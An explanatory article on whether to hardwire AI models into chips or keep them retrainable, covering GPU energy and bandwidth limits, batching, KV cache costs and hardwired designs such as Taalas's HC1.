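# Fixed-function chips or retrainable models: when to build an AI capability into hardware and when to keep it changeable

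## What does it mean to freeze an AI capability in hardware?

Most AI models today are stored as data, which a general-purpose processor loads from memory and runs. The same processor can load a different model a moment later. Engineers can also build some or all of a model into a chip's circuits. The chip then uses less energy and produces results faster, but the model is harder to change. This trade-off applies to any capability, meaning a separable job that an AI system does, such as recognising speech, screening prompts or writing text.

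### Models and chips

A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. Its *architecture* is the number and size of those layers and the operations they perform, in order. Its *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output for a given input. The weights take far more data to describe than the architecture. Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each (units that relate a word to the words before it), all specified in a short public configuration file. It has about 1.72 billion weights, according to *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026).

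During *training*, software runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to improve the outputs. *Inference* means running the trained network on new inputs, using the weights without changing them.

The usual programmable chip for both is the GPU (graphics processing unit). It loads its instructions and the model's weights from memory, so it can run models created after the chip was designed. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is a chip for one kind of work, with circuits that are fixed at manufacture. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose owner can reconfigure its logic and wiring after manufacture.

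Whether a capability is frozen depends on the chip's memory as much as its logic. Rewritable memory holds whatever the system last stored in it, while read-only memory is made with its contents as a physical pattern that the chip can never overwrite. A hardwired model stores its weights in read-only memory or in the wiring itself.

A wake-word detector, for example, is a small network in a smart speaker that processes microphone audio all day and outputs a single number, the likelihood that the last second or so of sound contained the phrase that wakes the device. Suppose the manufacturer ships it to detect "Hello Juno" but two years later, after a trademark dispute, needs it to detect "Hello Milo" instead.

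### Frozen weights and frozen hardware

Engineers use the word "frozen" for two different situations. In machine learning, a frozen model is one whose weights nobody is currently updating. The detector in the speaker is frozen in this way from the day it ships, and so are most models that people use. But the manufacturer can still choose to change the detector's weights, because they are stored in rewritable memory. It can retrain the network, send out a new file overnight, and restore the old file if the new one is worse.

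Frozen hardware is a chip whose circuits can run only one model. The owner can switch the chip off, replace it or ignore its output, but can never make it run a different model.

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for hardwired language models, starts from the observation that a deployed model's weights are mathematical constants, yet ordinary hardware fetches them from memory again for every token (the unit of text, about a short word, that a language model reads and writes). This is correct, and the fetching does waste energy. However, it only shows that the weights stay constant while the model produces an answer, as the "Hello Juno" weights did every day before the trademark dispute. Whether weights should stay constant for the life of the chip depends on how often the owner would want to replace them.

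Freezing a model in hardware fixes the rule that turns input into output, but the data the rule works on can still change. The input varies, and so does a language model's KV cache, which stores a record of the earlier text for use in generating each new token. A hardwired chatbot can therefore discuss law with one person and cookery with another. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that hardwiring the weights does not reduce the work of moving the cache around.

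### Five degrees of fixity

Several designs fall between a GPU and a chip that can run only one model, and it helps to sort them by what can't be changed after manufacturing.

| Degree | Fixed at manufacture | What "Hello Milo" requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Fully programmable | Nothing about the model | New weights, and a new architecture if wanted, in a download |
| 2. Common operations fixed | Circuits for the arithmetic that most networks share | New weights in a download, converted for the chip |
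| 3. Architecture fixed, weights loadable | The number, size and order of the layers | New weights for a network of exactly the same shape |
| 4. Weights hardwired, adapter changeable | The architecture and nearly all weights | A new adapter, if the fixed layers can support the new phrase |
| 5. Everything fixed | The architecture and all weights | A new chip in every speaker |

**Fully programmable.** The manufacturer records people saying the new phrase, retrains the network and sends the speakers a file. (A real speaker would use a small general processor rather than a GPU, but the procedure is the same.) If telling "Hello Milo" apart from ordinary speech takes a bigger network, the file can describe one, as long as the speaker has the memory and speed to run it. This flexibility uses a lot of energy. When Manohararajah and Thangarasa ran Qwen3-1.7B on an NVIDIA B300, a current data-centre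 GPU, less than 0.3% of the energy went to the model's arithmetic.

**Common operations fixed.** Google's TPU (Tensor Processing Unit) is an ASIC with dedicated circuits for multiplying large grids of numbers, which is the bulk of the work in almost any neural network. It accepts any weights and most architectures. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, a survey by Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), notes that such chips lose part of their energy advantage when a model departs from the shapes their designers assumed. In the small versions used in phones and similar devices, any operation the chip lacks has to run on the main processor, which can sharply increase the delay. A detector retrained with the same design would be unaffected, but one built on a novel kind of layer might run badly.

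**A chip can fix a model's architecture in its circuits but load the weights into memory**, so a new task needs a training run but no new chip. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who work at the chip company Exstill, propose a data-centre chip of this type, built for one language-model architecture. To show that this architecture can do varied work, they trained four sets of weights, one each for drafting text for a larger model to check, screening prompts and replies for safety, operating software tools, and answering financial questions. Nobody has yet manufactured the chip, and its performance figures are estimates from circuit simulation. For the speaker, swapping one phrase for another would be easy on such a chip, but listening for both at once might not be if the network has only one output.

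A chip can have a model's weights hardwired and still support a changeable adapter, a small set of weights that engineers add to a fixed model to alter its behaviour. The common kind is called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation. The start-up Taalas sells access to such a chip, the HC1, which has Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B built in. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas co-founder Bajic describes the model as largely hardwired, with support for LoRA adapters and an adjustable context window (the amount of text the model can consider at once).

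Whether the wake-word detector can be adapted to a new phrase depends on what its fixed layers learned. A network trained only to separate "Hello Juno" from all other sound may have lost the distinctions needed to recognise "Milo", and a small adapter is unlikely to recover them. A designer who expected the phrase to change would hardwire a network that recognises speech sounds in general and leave the choice of phrase to the changeable part.

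**Everything fixed.** *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* describes this end of the scale with the motto "One Model, One Chip", inspired by the game cartridges of the 1980s and 1990s. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes putting a language model's weights into the pattern of the chip's metal wires. The appeal is a smaller, more efficient chip. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) compares hardwired and loadable weights in a design for superconducting circuits, and reports that the loadable version needs 6.8 to 11 times as much logic, before counting the memory for the weights. But the speaker's manufacturer now has to order a new chip and get it into devices that are already in people's kitchens. The speakers already sold would probably keep answering to "Hello Juno" for as long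 as people used them.

The last two degrees differ only in how much can still be changed. Wright and colleagues describe a purely hypothetical kind of hardware, for now, that goes further than any of these designs because its own physics performs the calculation. For example, light could pass through a block of glass whose fine structure encodes the weights. They still consider leaving a small fraction of the weights reprogrammable, partly to correct for manufacturing errors and partly because experience with LoRA suggests that a few changeable weights can have a large effect.

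The FPGA does not fit on this scale. The five degrees assume that a circuit which matches the model more closely is harder to change afterwards, but an FPGA's circuit can match the model closely and still be replaced. Engineers can lay out the wake-word network on it as a dedicated circuit, even with the weights as constants in the logic, and then erase the whole thing. To support "Hello Milo", they would retrain the network, run the design software again and load the resulting configuration into each speaker. However, the reconfigurable wiring takes up space and uses energy, so an FPGA can generally do less with the same amount of silicon than an ASIC built for the same job.

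### From the 1980s to general models

Wright and colleagues trace hardwired neural networks to the 1980s, citing a 1988 paper on neural-network chips by Graf, Jackel and Hubbard. Around the same time, Psaltis and co-workers proposed optical networks based on holograms. Interest in analogue computers, both electronic and optical, has come in several waves since then. Wright and colleagues advocate the approach but concede that none of these waves had widespread commercial impact.

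One reason is that the models kept changing. For most of this period each task had its own network, so a hardwired chip would have done one narrow job. The preferred architectures changed too. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced much of the use of convolutional networks for images and recurrent networks for sequences. The largest networks now have around a trillion weights, at least a million times as many as those of the late 1990s, by Wright and colleagues' estimate. A chip with a state-of-the-art 1998 network built into it would have been very efficient, but the network would have been outdated within a few years.

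Programmable chips also influenced which models succeeded. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and later the transformer did well in substantial part because their arithmetic suited GPUs, as Wright and colleagues observe. Researchers could try a new architecture on a GPU immediately, and the architectures that ran well attracted more work.

Wright and colleagues write that a neural-network processor with unchangeable weights was "almost nonsensical" before foundation models, which are single large models that handle many tasks with little or no further training. People can now switch a model from translation to summarising by changing the prompt, while the underlying calculation stays the same. They therefore propose manufacturing new fixed hardware about once a year, in step with the release of new models. If the speaker's wake-word detector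 were replaced by a hardwired model that understood speech well enough to take the wake phrase as an instruction, the manufacturer could switch to "Hello Milo" by changing the input, without new weights.

I find this argument about breadth partly convincing, but a model that covers many tasks can still go out of date, and when it does, this affects all of those tasks at once.

Wright and colleagues assume in their schedule that devices will be replaced every year, and they list the resulting waste among the unsolved problems. Bajic concedes that the model in Taalas's first chip is "clearly not on the leading edge".

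Manohararajah and Thangarasa would instead fix the architecture, keep the weights loadable and train a specialised model for each job, because a model built for every task does arithmetic that a narrow question does not need. Wright and colleagues assume that a general model's weights will stay useful long enough to recover the cost of manufacturing a chip, while Manohararajah and Thangarasa assume this only of the architecture. Their approach looks safer, since new weights for an existing architecture appear far more often than a new architecture displaces an old one, but it gives up the extra savings of hardwired weights.

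At least one large chip company wants both kinds of hardware. AMD (2026) announced in August that it would buy Taalas. It completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). AMD plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs in complete systems.

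## What does it cost to keep a chip programmable?

To generate each token, a GPU reads the model's weights and the conversation's KV cache from memory, then multiplies and adds. It has to reread the weights for every token because the memory on the processor is far too small to hold them. Software launches each operation as a small program called a kernel, and the chip's cores fetch and decode the kernel's instructions. The model needs the multiplying and adding on any hardware, but much of the rest happens because the chip has to be able to run other models too.

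These overheads matter most while the model is generating its answer, because the GPU processes the whole prompt at once but has to repeat the routine for every output token. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that generating output uses most of a request's energy. In the case it fitted, each extra output token took about 1.72 joules, and processing the prompt added almost nothing. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) points out that long prompts increase the share of energy used to process the prompt.

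### The speed limit for a single user

A data-centre GPU keeps the weights in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips next to the processor. Each new token depends on the previous one, so the GPU can't start on several tokens of the same answer at once. If the model uses all of its weights for every token, the GPU has to read all of them every time. This sets an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

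A model with 8 billion weights stored at 8 bits each occupies 8 GB. NVIDIA's B200 and B300 can both read 8 TB per second, so one pass through the weights, which produces one token, takes at least a millisecond. That limits a single user to 1,000 tokens per second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives a limit of 2,000 for a model of this size on a B200 at 4 bits per weight, because the GPU has half as much to read. A flagship phone with a bandwidth of about 77 GB per second can't exceed 19 tokens per second with the same 4-bit model.

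Faster arithmetic would not raise any of these limits. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits on the A100, an older NVIDIA GPU. The chip can do enough arithmetic for roughly 10,000 tokens per second, but its memory can supply the weights only about 145 times per second.

Operators can split a model across several GPUs, which then read their parts at the same time. But the GPUs have to exchange results, and the time they spend waiting limits the speedup. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the theoretical limits, estimates that Llama-405B levels off at about 750 tokens per second per user on systems with HBM3e, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory.

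The formula gives a maximum speed, and real systems run slower. When Manohararajah and Thangarasa ran Llama 3.1 8B with 16-bit weights on a B300, a token took 3.85 ms, while reading the 16 GB of weights takes at least 2 ms.

For each token it generates, the chip also reads the KV cache, which grows with the conversation. For Qwen3-1.7B, the small model from the previous section, the cache takes 112 KiB for each token of earlier text. At 16,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long report, the cache is 1.9 GB, nearly as much as the 2 GB of weights.

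### The least energy a token can take

Suppose a chip moved no data, scheduled nothing, never sat idle and only did the model's arithmetic. The energy it used would be a floor for every chip running that model with the same kind of arithmetic circuit. Manohararajah and Thangarasa calculate this floor by counting multiply-accumulates, each of which is one multiplication followed by adding the result to a running total:

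multiply-accumulates per token = P + 2 × layers × heads × head dimension × context length

P is the number of weights, and the model multiplies by each weight once per token. The rest is attention, the step that relates the new token to all the earlier ones. Each attention head represents a token by short lists of numbers, whose length is the head dimension. To compute a relevance score for an earlier token, the head multiplies the new token's list by a list stored for the earlier token, its key. It then multiplies this score by a second stored list, the value, to bring in the earlier token's information. These two multiplications account for the factor of 2, and the KV cache contains the stored keys and values.

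For Qwen3-1.7B, with its 28 layers of 16 heads, a head dimension of 128 and a context of 16,384 tokens, the calculation is:

- attention: 2 × 28 × 16 × 128 × 16,384 = 1.88 billion
- total: 1.72 billion + 1.88 billion = 3.60 billion
- energy: 3.60 billion × 246 femtojoules = 0.89 millijoules (mJ)

A femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule. Manohararajah and Thangarasa got the figure of 246 femtojoules by laying out a standard circuit for 8-bit arithmetic in a 5-nanometre-class manufacturing process and simulating it gate by gate on data from a real model layer. A different circuit would change this minimum somewhat, and a different model with equally good answers could have a lower one.

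They then measured the same model on a B300, using the average power of the whole GPU board while it generated text. Each user had a conversation of about 16,000 tokens.

| Users at once | Time between a user's tokens | Energy per token | Total tokens per second | Multiple of the 0.89 mJ floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.15 ms | 994 mJ | 445 | 1,120 |
| 4 | 2.95 ms | 459 mJ | 1,284 | 518 |
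| 8 | 4.09 ms | 382 mJ | 1,830 | 431 |
| 16 | 6.35 ms | 347 mJ | 2,346 | 391 |

With one user, arithmetic uses less than a thousandth of the energy, but there are several reasons to be careful with this result.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa's company wants to sell a chip that would compete with the GPU for this work. They used vLLM, a common program for serving language models, as shipped. They say most operators do the same, but they expect hand-tuned software to cut their ratios against the GPU by about half. That would still leave the single-user figure at more than 500 times the floor.

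The test also favors their argument, because a B300 is built for models far larger than 1.7 billion weights and does better as the model grows. When it served sixteen users with a 4-billion-weight model from the same family, it used 222 times that model's floor, compared with 391 times the floor for the 1.7-billion-weight model.

The floor also allows no energy for moving data, so no working chip can reach it. By Exstill's own estimate, its unbuilt design would use 3.4 times the floor on the unchanged Qwen3-1.7B. On the other hand, the table covers only the GPU board. GPUs typically use more than 60% of a server's energy, according to *TokenPowerBench*, but the main processor, memory and fans use energy too, so a server uses more electricity per token than the table shows.

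### Where the rest of the energy goes

Waiting for memory accounts for only a small part of the time a GPU takes to generate a token when a small model serves one user, although it is the usual explanation. Reading 3.9 GB of weights and cache at the B300's full bandwidth takes about 0.5 ms, while the token takes 2.15 ms.

To find the missing time, Manohararajah and Thangarasa timed seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, each serving one user with a short conversation. The smallest had a sixteenth of the weights of the largest but was only about three times as fast. A straight line through the results gives about 0.17 ms per gigabyte of weights, plus a fixed 1.1 ms that the GPU would need even for a model with no weights. In the 16,000-token test, this fixed time was longer, around 1.6 ms.

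They attribute most of the fixed time to the layers of software and programmable hardware between the model and the arithmetic units. For every token, the GPU has to start a long chain of small kernels, each depending on the one before. This explanation is plausible because the time barely changes with the size of the model or the number of users, but they inferred it from that pattern and did not profile the software.

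The board draws power the whole time, so the energy divides roughly as the time does. For one user of Qwen3-1.7B, about a quarter of the energy goes to moving data and nearly all the rest to the fixed overhead. With sixteen users, moving data takes about 4 of the 6.35 ms. The weights matter more in larger models. For Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits, the part that grows with model size takes about 2.8 of the 3.85 ms.

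*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) models the energy a request uses on the GPU as the sum of arithmetic and memory movement, with no separate term for scheduling. That should work reasonably well for a large model on a busy GPU, but it could badly underestimate the energy used by a small model serving one person.

Newer manufacturing processes are unlikely to close the gap. In *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) observed that different parts of chip technology improve at different rates. According to figures Manohararajah and Thangarasa take from that paper, the energy needed for arithmetic fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3 between the 45 nm and 7 nm generations, while the energy needed to send a signal along a wire fell by a factor of less than two. Memory bandwidth has also improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. *AI Hardware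 Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that peak arithmetic speed grew about sevenfold from the A100 to the B200, while bandwidth grew only about fourfold.

Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2011) studied the overhead of running instructions in H.264 encoding, which compresses high-definition video. Their paper, *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips*, updates a 2010 conference paper. A general-purpose chip with four processors used 500 times as much energy per frame as an ASIC. Each instruction took about 140,000 femtojoules, while the simple arithmetic it carried out needed hundreds of femtojoules.

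Hameed and colleagues then customised the processors step by step. Adding general-purpose parallel units, loosely similar to a GPU's, cut the energy tenfold but left it at 50 times the ASIC's. Adding large units built for particular steps of video encoding, each doing hundreds of operations per instruction, brought it within a factor of three of the ASIC's. The chip was still running instructions, so most of the 500-fold gap came from doing too little arithmetic per instruction rather than from having instructions at all.

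AI chips already apply this lesson. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, describes how Google's TPU passes data through a 256-by-256 grid of arithmetic units, so that the chip can use each number it fetches more than 100 times. He says this reduces the overhead per operation more than tenfold. However, the chip can reuse a weight only when it has several inputs to multiply by it, and generating an answer for a single user supplies only one new token at a time.

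### Batching

GPU operators get those extra inputs by batching requests from other users. The GPU generates the next token for many conversations in one step, so it reads the weights and starts each kernel once for the whole batch rather than once per user.

Batching requests can greatly increase how much of a GPU's capacity is used. Lian and colleagues cite measurements in which a single request used 5 to 10% of a GPU's effective capacity, while a batch of 64 requests to a 7-billion-weight model used 80 to 90%. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) found that larger batches can also lower the energy per token on NVIDIA's H100 and H200 by spreading fixed energy use over more tokens. Comparing a specialised chip with a GPU serving one person is therefore a poor guide to the cost per token in a busy data centre.

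In the B300 test, though, sixteen users cut the energy per token only by about a factor of three. The long conversations are the main reason. Users can share the weights but not their KV caches, so the memory traffic for each token is:

bytes read per token = weights ÷ users + one user's KV cache

With one user, the traffic per token is 2 + 1.9 = 3.9 GB. With sixteen, it is 0.125 + 1.9, or about 2 GB, so batching only halves the traffic. If the conversations were 1,000 tokens long, each cache would be about 0.12 GB, and batching sixteen users would cut the traffic per token to roughly a ninth.

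In the measurements with long conversations, each added user lengthened the step by about 0.28 ms, which uses about 240 mJ at the power the board drew with sixteen users. If the trend continued, adding more users could not reduce the energy per token below about 240 mJ, which is still about 270 times the floor.

Every user in a batch has to wait for the whole step to finish, and going from one user to sixteen tripled the time between each user's tokens. Manohararajah and Thangarasa therefore score chips on energy multiplied by delay. On this measure, sixteen users come out about the same as one, at 2.20 joule-milliseconds compared with 2.14, although the figure is lower for batch sizes in between.

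This measure seems to overstate the GPU's disadvantage when a person is reading the output. Lian and colleagues give the industry's target for fluent text as 50 to 100 ms per token, and the B300 with sixteen users takes 6.35 ms. The reader would not notice the difference between 6.35 ms and 2.15 ms, but the operator would notice using a third of the energy. Delay matters much more when another program is waiting for the output, for example when a small model has to check a message before a larger one can answer it.

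Users also wait for the first word, because the GPU has to process their prompt before it can answer. Processing a long prompt all at once would interrupt everyone else's answers, so serving systems split it into chunks and generate tokens for other users in between. Smaller chunks make the interruptions shorter, but the GPU has to reread the weights for each chunk.

Lian and colleagues measured how much this reduces output, using a 32-billion-weight model on eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs. With 8,000-token contexts, the smallest chunks reduced total output by 15%, from 6,400 to 5,440 tokens per second. With 64,000-token contexts, the loss was 60%, from 5,130 to 2,050. They removed all pauses between requests to imitate software agents that call a model in a tight loop, and they describe this as the worst case for such systems. With human-like pauses and a more typical chunk size, the loss at 64,000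 tokens was 1.9%.

Batching also requires several requests for the same model at the same time. A cloud service can usually find sixteen users at once, but a robot or a kitchen speaker has only its own work to do. The single-user comparison is the fair one for such devices, although nobody would put a data-centre GPU in them.

### The cost in circuit size

Programmability takes up space as well as energy. Rewritable memory needs circuits for both reading and writing. Wright and colleagues cite an example in which a programmable memory cell is more than ten times the size of a read-only one. Larger cells also put the weights further apart, so signals travel along longer wires, which takes more time and energy.

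*Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* shows that keeping a chip programmable can require more logic as well as more memory. The design generates small images using superconducting circuits, whose switching elements are called Josephson junctions. The version that draws digits needs about 2.8 million junctions with hardwired weights and 31 million with loadable weights, the 11-fold end of the range in the previous section. Loadable weights need more junctions because the circuit has to handle any value a weight could take instead of one known value. Storing the weights would add at least another 2.2 million.

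These numbers come from design software and a cost model, since nobody has built the circuit. They count components rather than energy, and memory takes unusually many components in superconducting logic. The direction of the result probably holds for ordinary silicon, but the factor of 11 may well not.

### What hardwired weights cannot remove

A chip with hardwired weights doesn't need to fetch them, but it must still store the KV cache in rewritable memory, read it for every token and do the attention arithmetic. The formulas above show how much work this leaves for Qwen3-1.7B, assuming the cache stays in 16-bit format, as in the B300 test.

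| Length of each conversation | KV cache per user | Attention's share of the arithmetic | Cache's share of memory reads, one user | Cache's share of memory reads, sixteen users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.12 GB | 6% | 6% | 48% |
| 16,000 tokens | 1.9 GB | 52% | 49% | 94% |
| 128,000 tokens | 15 GB | 90% | 88% | 99% |

Hardwiring the weights would remove almost all of the memory traffic for one person having a short conversation. For sixteen people with 16,000-token conversations, it would remove only about 6%, because batching lets them share each read of the weights. Since batching already saves some of the same energy, a hardwired chip offers a much smaller benefit over a busy GPU than over a lightly used one. Most of the remaining benefit comes from avoiding the GPU's scheduling overhead, which a chip with a fixed architecture does whether or not its weights are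 hardwired.

Reading the cache from external memory also brings back the speed limit. Suppose a chip had Qwen3-1.7B's weights built in but kept the cache in external memory as fast as the B300's. Reading the 1.9 GB cache for a 16,000-token conversation would take 0.23 ms per token, limiting that user to about 4,200 tokens per second, however fast the rest of the circuit was. To go faster, the designer has to put the cache on the chip, which leaves less space for the weights.

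Designers can make the cache smaller. In Qwen3-1.7B, pairs of attention heads already share keys and values, which halves the cache. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 would halve it again, possibly with some loss of quality. But these changes help GPUs too, so they do little to favour hardwiring.

The wake-word detector in the speaker is an easier case. It needs only the last second or so of sound, so its working memory stays small no matter how long the speaker has been listening, and nearly all the data it would otherwise have to fetch is weights.

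## How is a trained model built into a chip?

To hardwire a model, engineers store its weights permanently and build circuits that multiply by them. These circuits can take up far more space than the storage. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* estimates the chip area that GPT-oss 120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, would need under the most obvious design, in which every weight gets its own small arithmetic circuit. Each circuit needs more than 200 transistors, and a 5-nanometre manufacturing process fits about 138 million transistors into a square millimetre. The circuits for the model's 120 billion weights would therefore cover about 176,000 mm². Factories can't print a single chip much larger than 800 mm², so the model would need more than 200 of the largest possible chips, each with a different pattern.

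Three digital designs try to pack the weights more tightly.

| Design | Where the weights are | Where the KV cache is | Model | Stage reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taalas HC1 | Read-only memory | Rewritable memory on the chip | Llama 3.1 8B | Working chip that developers can use online |
| Hardwired-Neurons | The routes of metal wires | Rewritable memory on the chip, with external memory for the overflow | GPT-oss 120B | Circuit layout and simulation |
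| Immutable Tensor | Logic built separately for each weight | The computer that the chip plugs into | TinyLlama 1.1B and Llama 2 7B | Cost model and a small FPGA test |

### Taalas's HC1

The HC1 is a single 815 mm² chip with about 53 billion transistors, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes in a 6-nanometre process, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. Bajic describes its main principle as merging storage and computation. A GPU moves the weights to its arithmetic units, but in the HC1 the weights stay in place and the data moves past them. The numbers representing the latest token enter the first layer, circuits next to the stored weights multiply them by those weights, and the results pass to the next layer. The chip has no external high-bandwidth memory.

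Bajic does not describe the multiplying circuit, but the transistor count rules out some possibilities. With 8 billion weights, the chip has fewer than seven transistors per weight, including those used for everything else. An ordinary cell of SRAM, the fast rewritable memory on most processors, uses six transistors to store one bit, so a 3-bit weight would take 18. The Hardwired-Neurons paper estimates that a circuit that multiplies by one fixed 4-bit weight takes 42.5 transistors on average. So the HC1 must store its weights much more densely than SRAM, and it can't have a conventional multiplier for each one.

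The KV cache and any adapter still need rewritable memory, and *AMD macht ernst* (2026) reports that the chip has SRAM for this. Having to fit the cache in SRAM probably limits the length of a conversation severely. Llama 3.1 8B's cache takes 128 KiB per token at 16 bits per number. Taalas measured the chip's speed with 1,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of output, which would need a cache of about 0.26 GB. In ordinary SRAM, that would take nearly 13 billion transistors, about a quarter of the chip's total. A cache for the full 128,000-token window that Meta advertises would take about 800 billion, fifteen times as many as the chip has. Even compressed to a quarter of that size, it would not fit.

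Taalas reports about 17,000 tokens per second for each user. To match this speed, a chip that kept its 3-bit weights in external memory would have to read all 3 GB of them for every token. That is 51 TB per second, more than six times the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's B200.

NVIDIA's H200 generates about 230 tokens per second on the same model, according to NVIDIA figures reported by heise online. The article also cites the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which measured 609 for Groq, 916 for SambaNova and 1,936 for Cerebras, all companies with specialised chips. Part of the HC1's lead over these systems may come from its very small weights, because 3-bit weights would give any chip less data to handle.

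The speed claim has some outside support. When heise online tried Taalas's own public demonstration, a chatbot, it got almost 16,000 tokens per second, though the article notes that no independent benchmarks existed yet. The trial did not test Taalas's other claims, that the system uses a tenth of the power of existing ones and costs a twentieth as much to build. The speed is also for one user, while a GPU can answer many users in a batch. Bajic gives no figure for the HC1's total output across users, so a data-centre operator can't yet tell how many GPUs it would replace.

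### What fewer bits cost

The HC1 achieves its density partly through quantisation, or storing weights with fewer bits. A 3-bit weight can take only eight values. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1 and the eight permitted values are evenly spaced from −0.875 to 0.875. A weight of 0.30 then rounds to 0.375. The rounding error can be as large as 0.125, compared with at most about 0.016 for 6 bits. Many of these errors cancel when a neuron adds up thousands of inputs, but some error remains and carries over to later layers.

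Taalas stored some of the weights in a custom 3-bit format and others in 6 bits. Bajic admits that this makes the model's answers worse than those of the same model on a GPU, but does not say by how much. He says the second generation will use a standard 4-bit format to address the problem. As heise online points out, it is unclear how much the loss matters on tasks harder than simple conversation.

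In principle, the accuracy loss can be small. The methods GPTQ and AWQ use sample data to choose how to round the weights. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* cites work on them as showing accuracy losses below 1% at 4 bits and even at 3. But those results come from other models and formats, so they don't show how well Taalas's version of Llama works.

The paper's own design has a similar gap. It hardwires 4-bit weights and sets the smallest ones, typically 15 to 25%, to zero, but the paper's discussion of accuracy relies on studies of 8-bit weights. The paper leaves testing on standard benchmarks to future work.

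GPT-oss 120B is a better candidate because OpenAI released most of its weights in a 4-bit format. A chip designer can copy those weights without rounding them again, so the quality of the hardwired model's output would be close to what it is on a GPU.

Quantisation is also a bigger commitment in a hardwired chip, because nobody can load a 4-bit version later if the 3-bit one makes too many mistakes. On the HC1, an adapter might make up for some of the lost accuracy.

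### A neuron made of wires

A neuron, the unit that produces one of a layer's output numbers, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In GPT-oss 120B, a typical neuron has 2,880 inputs, but a 4-bit weight can have only 16 different values, so many inputs must share the same weight. The Hardwired-Neurons design takes advantage of this by adding together the inputs that share a weight before multiplying.

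A neuron with eight inputs and three possible weights shows how this works:

| Input | 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |

The usual method takes eight multiplications: 6 − 5 + 4 + 3.5 − 1 + 8 + 3 − 2 = 16.5. Grouping the inputs by weight takes three:

- weight 2: (3 + 2 + 4) × 2 = 18
- weight −1: (5 + 1 + 2) × −1 = −8
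- weight 0.5: (7 + 6) × 0.5 = 6.5
- total: 18 − 8 + 6.5 = 16.5

For the real neuron, the same method reduces 2,880 multiplications to 16. It doesn't save any additions, since the chip still has to add up all the inputs, but the design simplifies the adding. Each input arrives one binary digit at a time, starting with the lowest place value, so the circuit only has to count ones. In the example, the inputs with weight 2 are 3, 2 and 4, or 011, 010 and 100 in binary. The units column has one 1, the twos column has two and the fours column has one, which gives 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. Sending the digits one after another takes longer than sending them all at once, but the counting circuits are much smaller than full adders.

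Each neuron on the chip has 16 regions, one for each possible weight. A metal wire carries each input to the region for its weight, and this route is the only record of the weight. To change a weight from 2 to −1, an engineer would move the end of one wire to the region for −1.

The factory makes the transistors underneath before it adds these wires, so they have to work for any set of weights. The designers therefore divide the counting circuits into slices with 32 input places each and use the wiring to assign slices to regions. Each region may leave up to 31 places empty in its last slice, so 16 regions may leave up to 496 empty. A neuron with 2,880 inputs could therefore need as many as 3,376 places. The design provides 106 slices, or 3,392 places, which is enough for any set of weights.

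The designers tested the idea by laying out a block with 131,072 weights in three ways. Hardwiring the weights into individual silicon circuits took 14.3 times the area of an SRAM that could store them. Encoding them in the wiring took 0.95 times that area, including the circuits for the arithmetic. This is the paper's most convincing result because it compares detailed layouts of the same small task.

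However, the paper does not explain how the design handles the scale factor that each block of 32 weights shares in OpenAI's 4-bit format. Two weights with the same 4 bits can have different values if they belong to different blocks, so the chip can't add their inputs together before multiplying by the weight. It would need extra circuits to apply the scale factors, or a version of the model without scale factors.

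### Why only a few layers change

A factory makes a chip's transistors first and then adds layers of metal wiring on top, printing each pattern through a photomask, a kind of stencil. Chips with the same pattern in a layer can share that layer's mask, so a designer who keeps the weights in a few layers needs new masks only for those layers to change the weights.

The Hardwired-Neurons design encodes the weights in four upper wiring layers, M8 to M11. All 16 chips of the full system share 60 of the 70 masks, including the most expensive ones, which print the finest details. The factory could make wafers up to layer M7 in advance and finish them when new weights arrive.

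Taalas claims that only two of a chip's more than 100 layers change from one design to the next, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). This is plausible for read-only memory, which can store each bit as the presence or absence of a connection at a particular point, so one layer of connections can store a very large number of bits.

It is less clear how different the next model can be. In the Hardwired-Neurons design, the shared layers fix the number of neurons and inputs, so changing the upper wiring gives the same architecture new weights. Its designers list changes to the model's dimensions as future work. Bajic claims more broadly that Taalas can turn any model into a chip, and he planned to put a second, larger model on the HC1 platform. If two new layers are enough for that, the layers underneath must be able to support several architectures.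 Taalas has publicly shown only one model so far.

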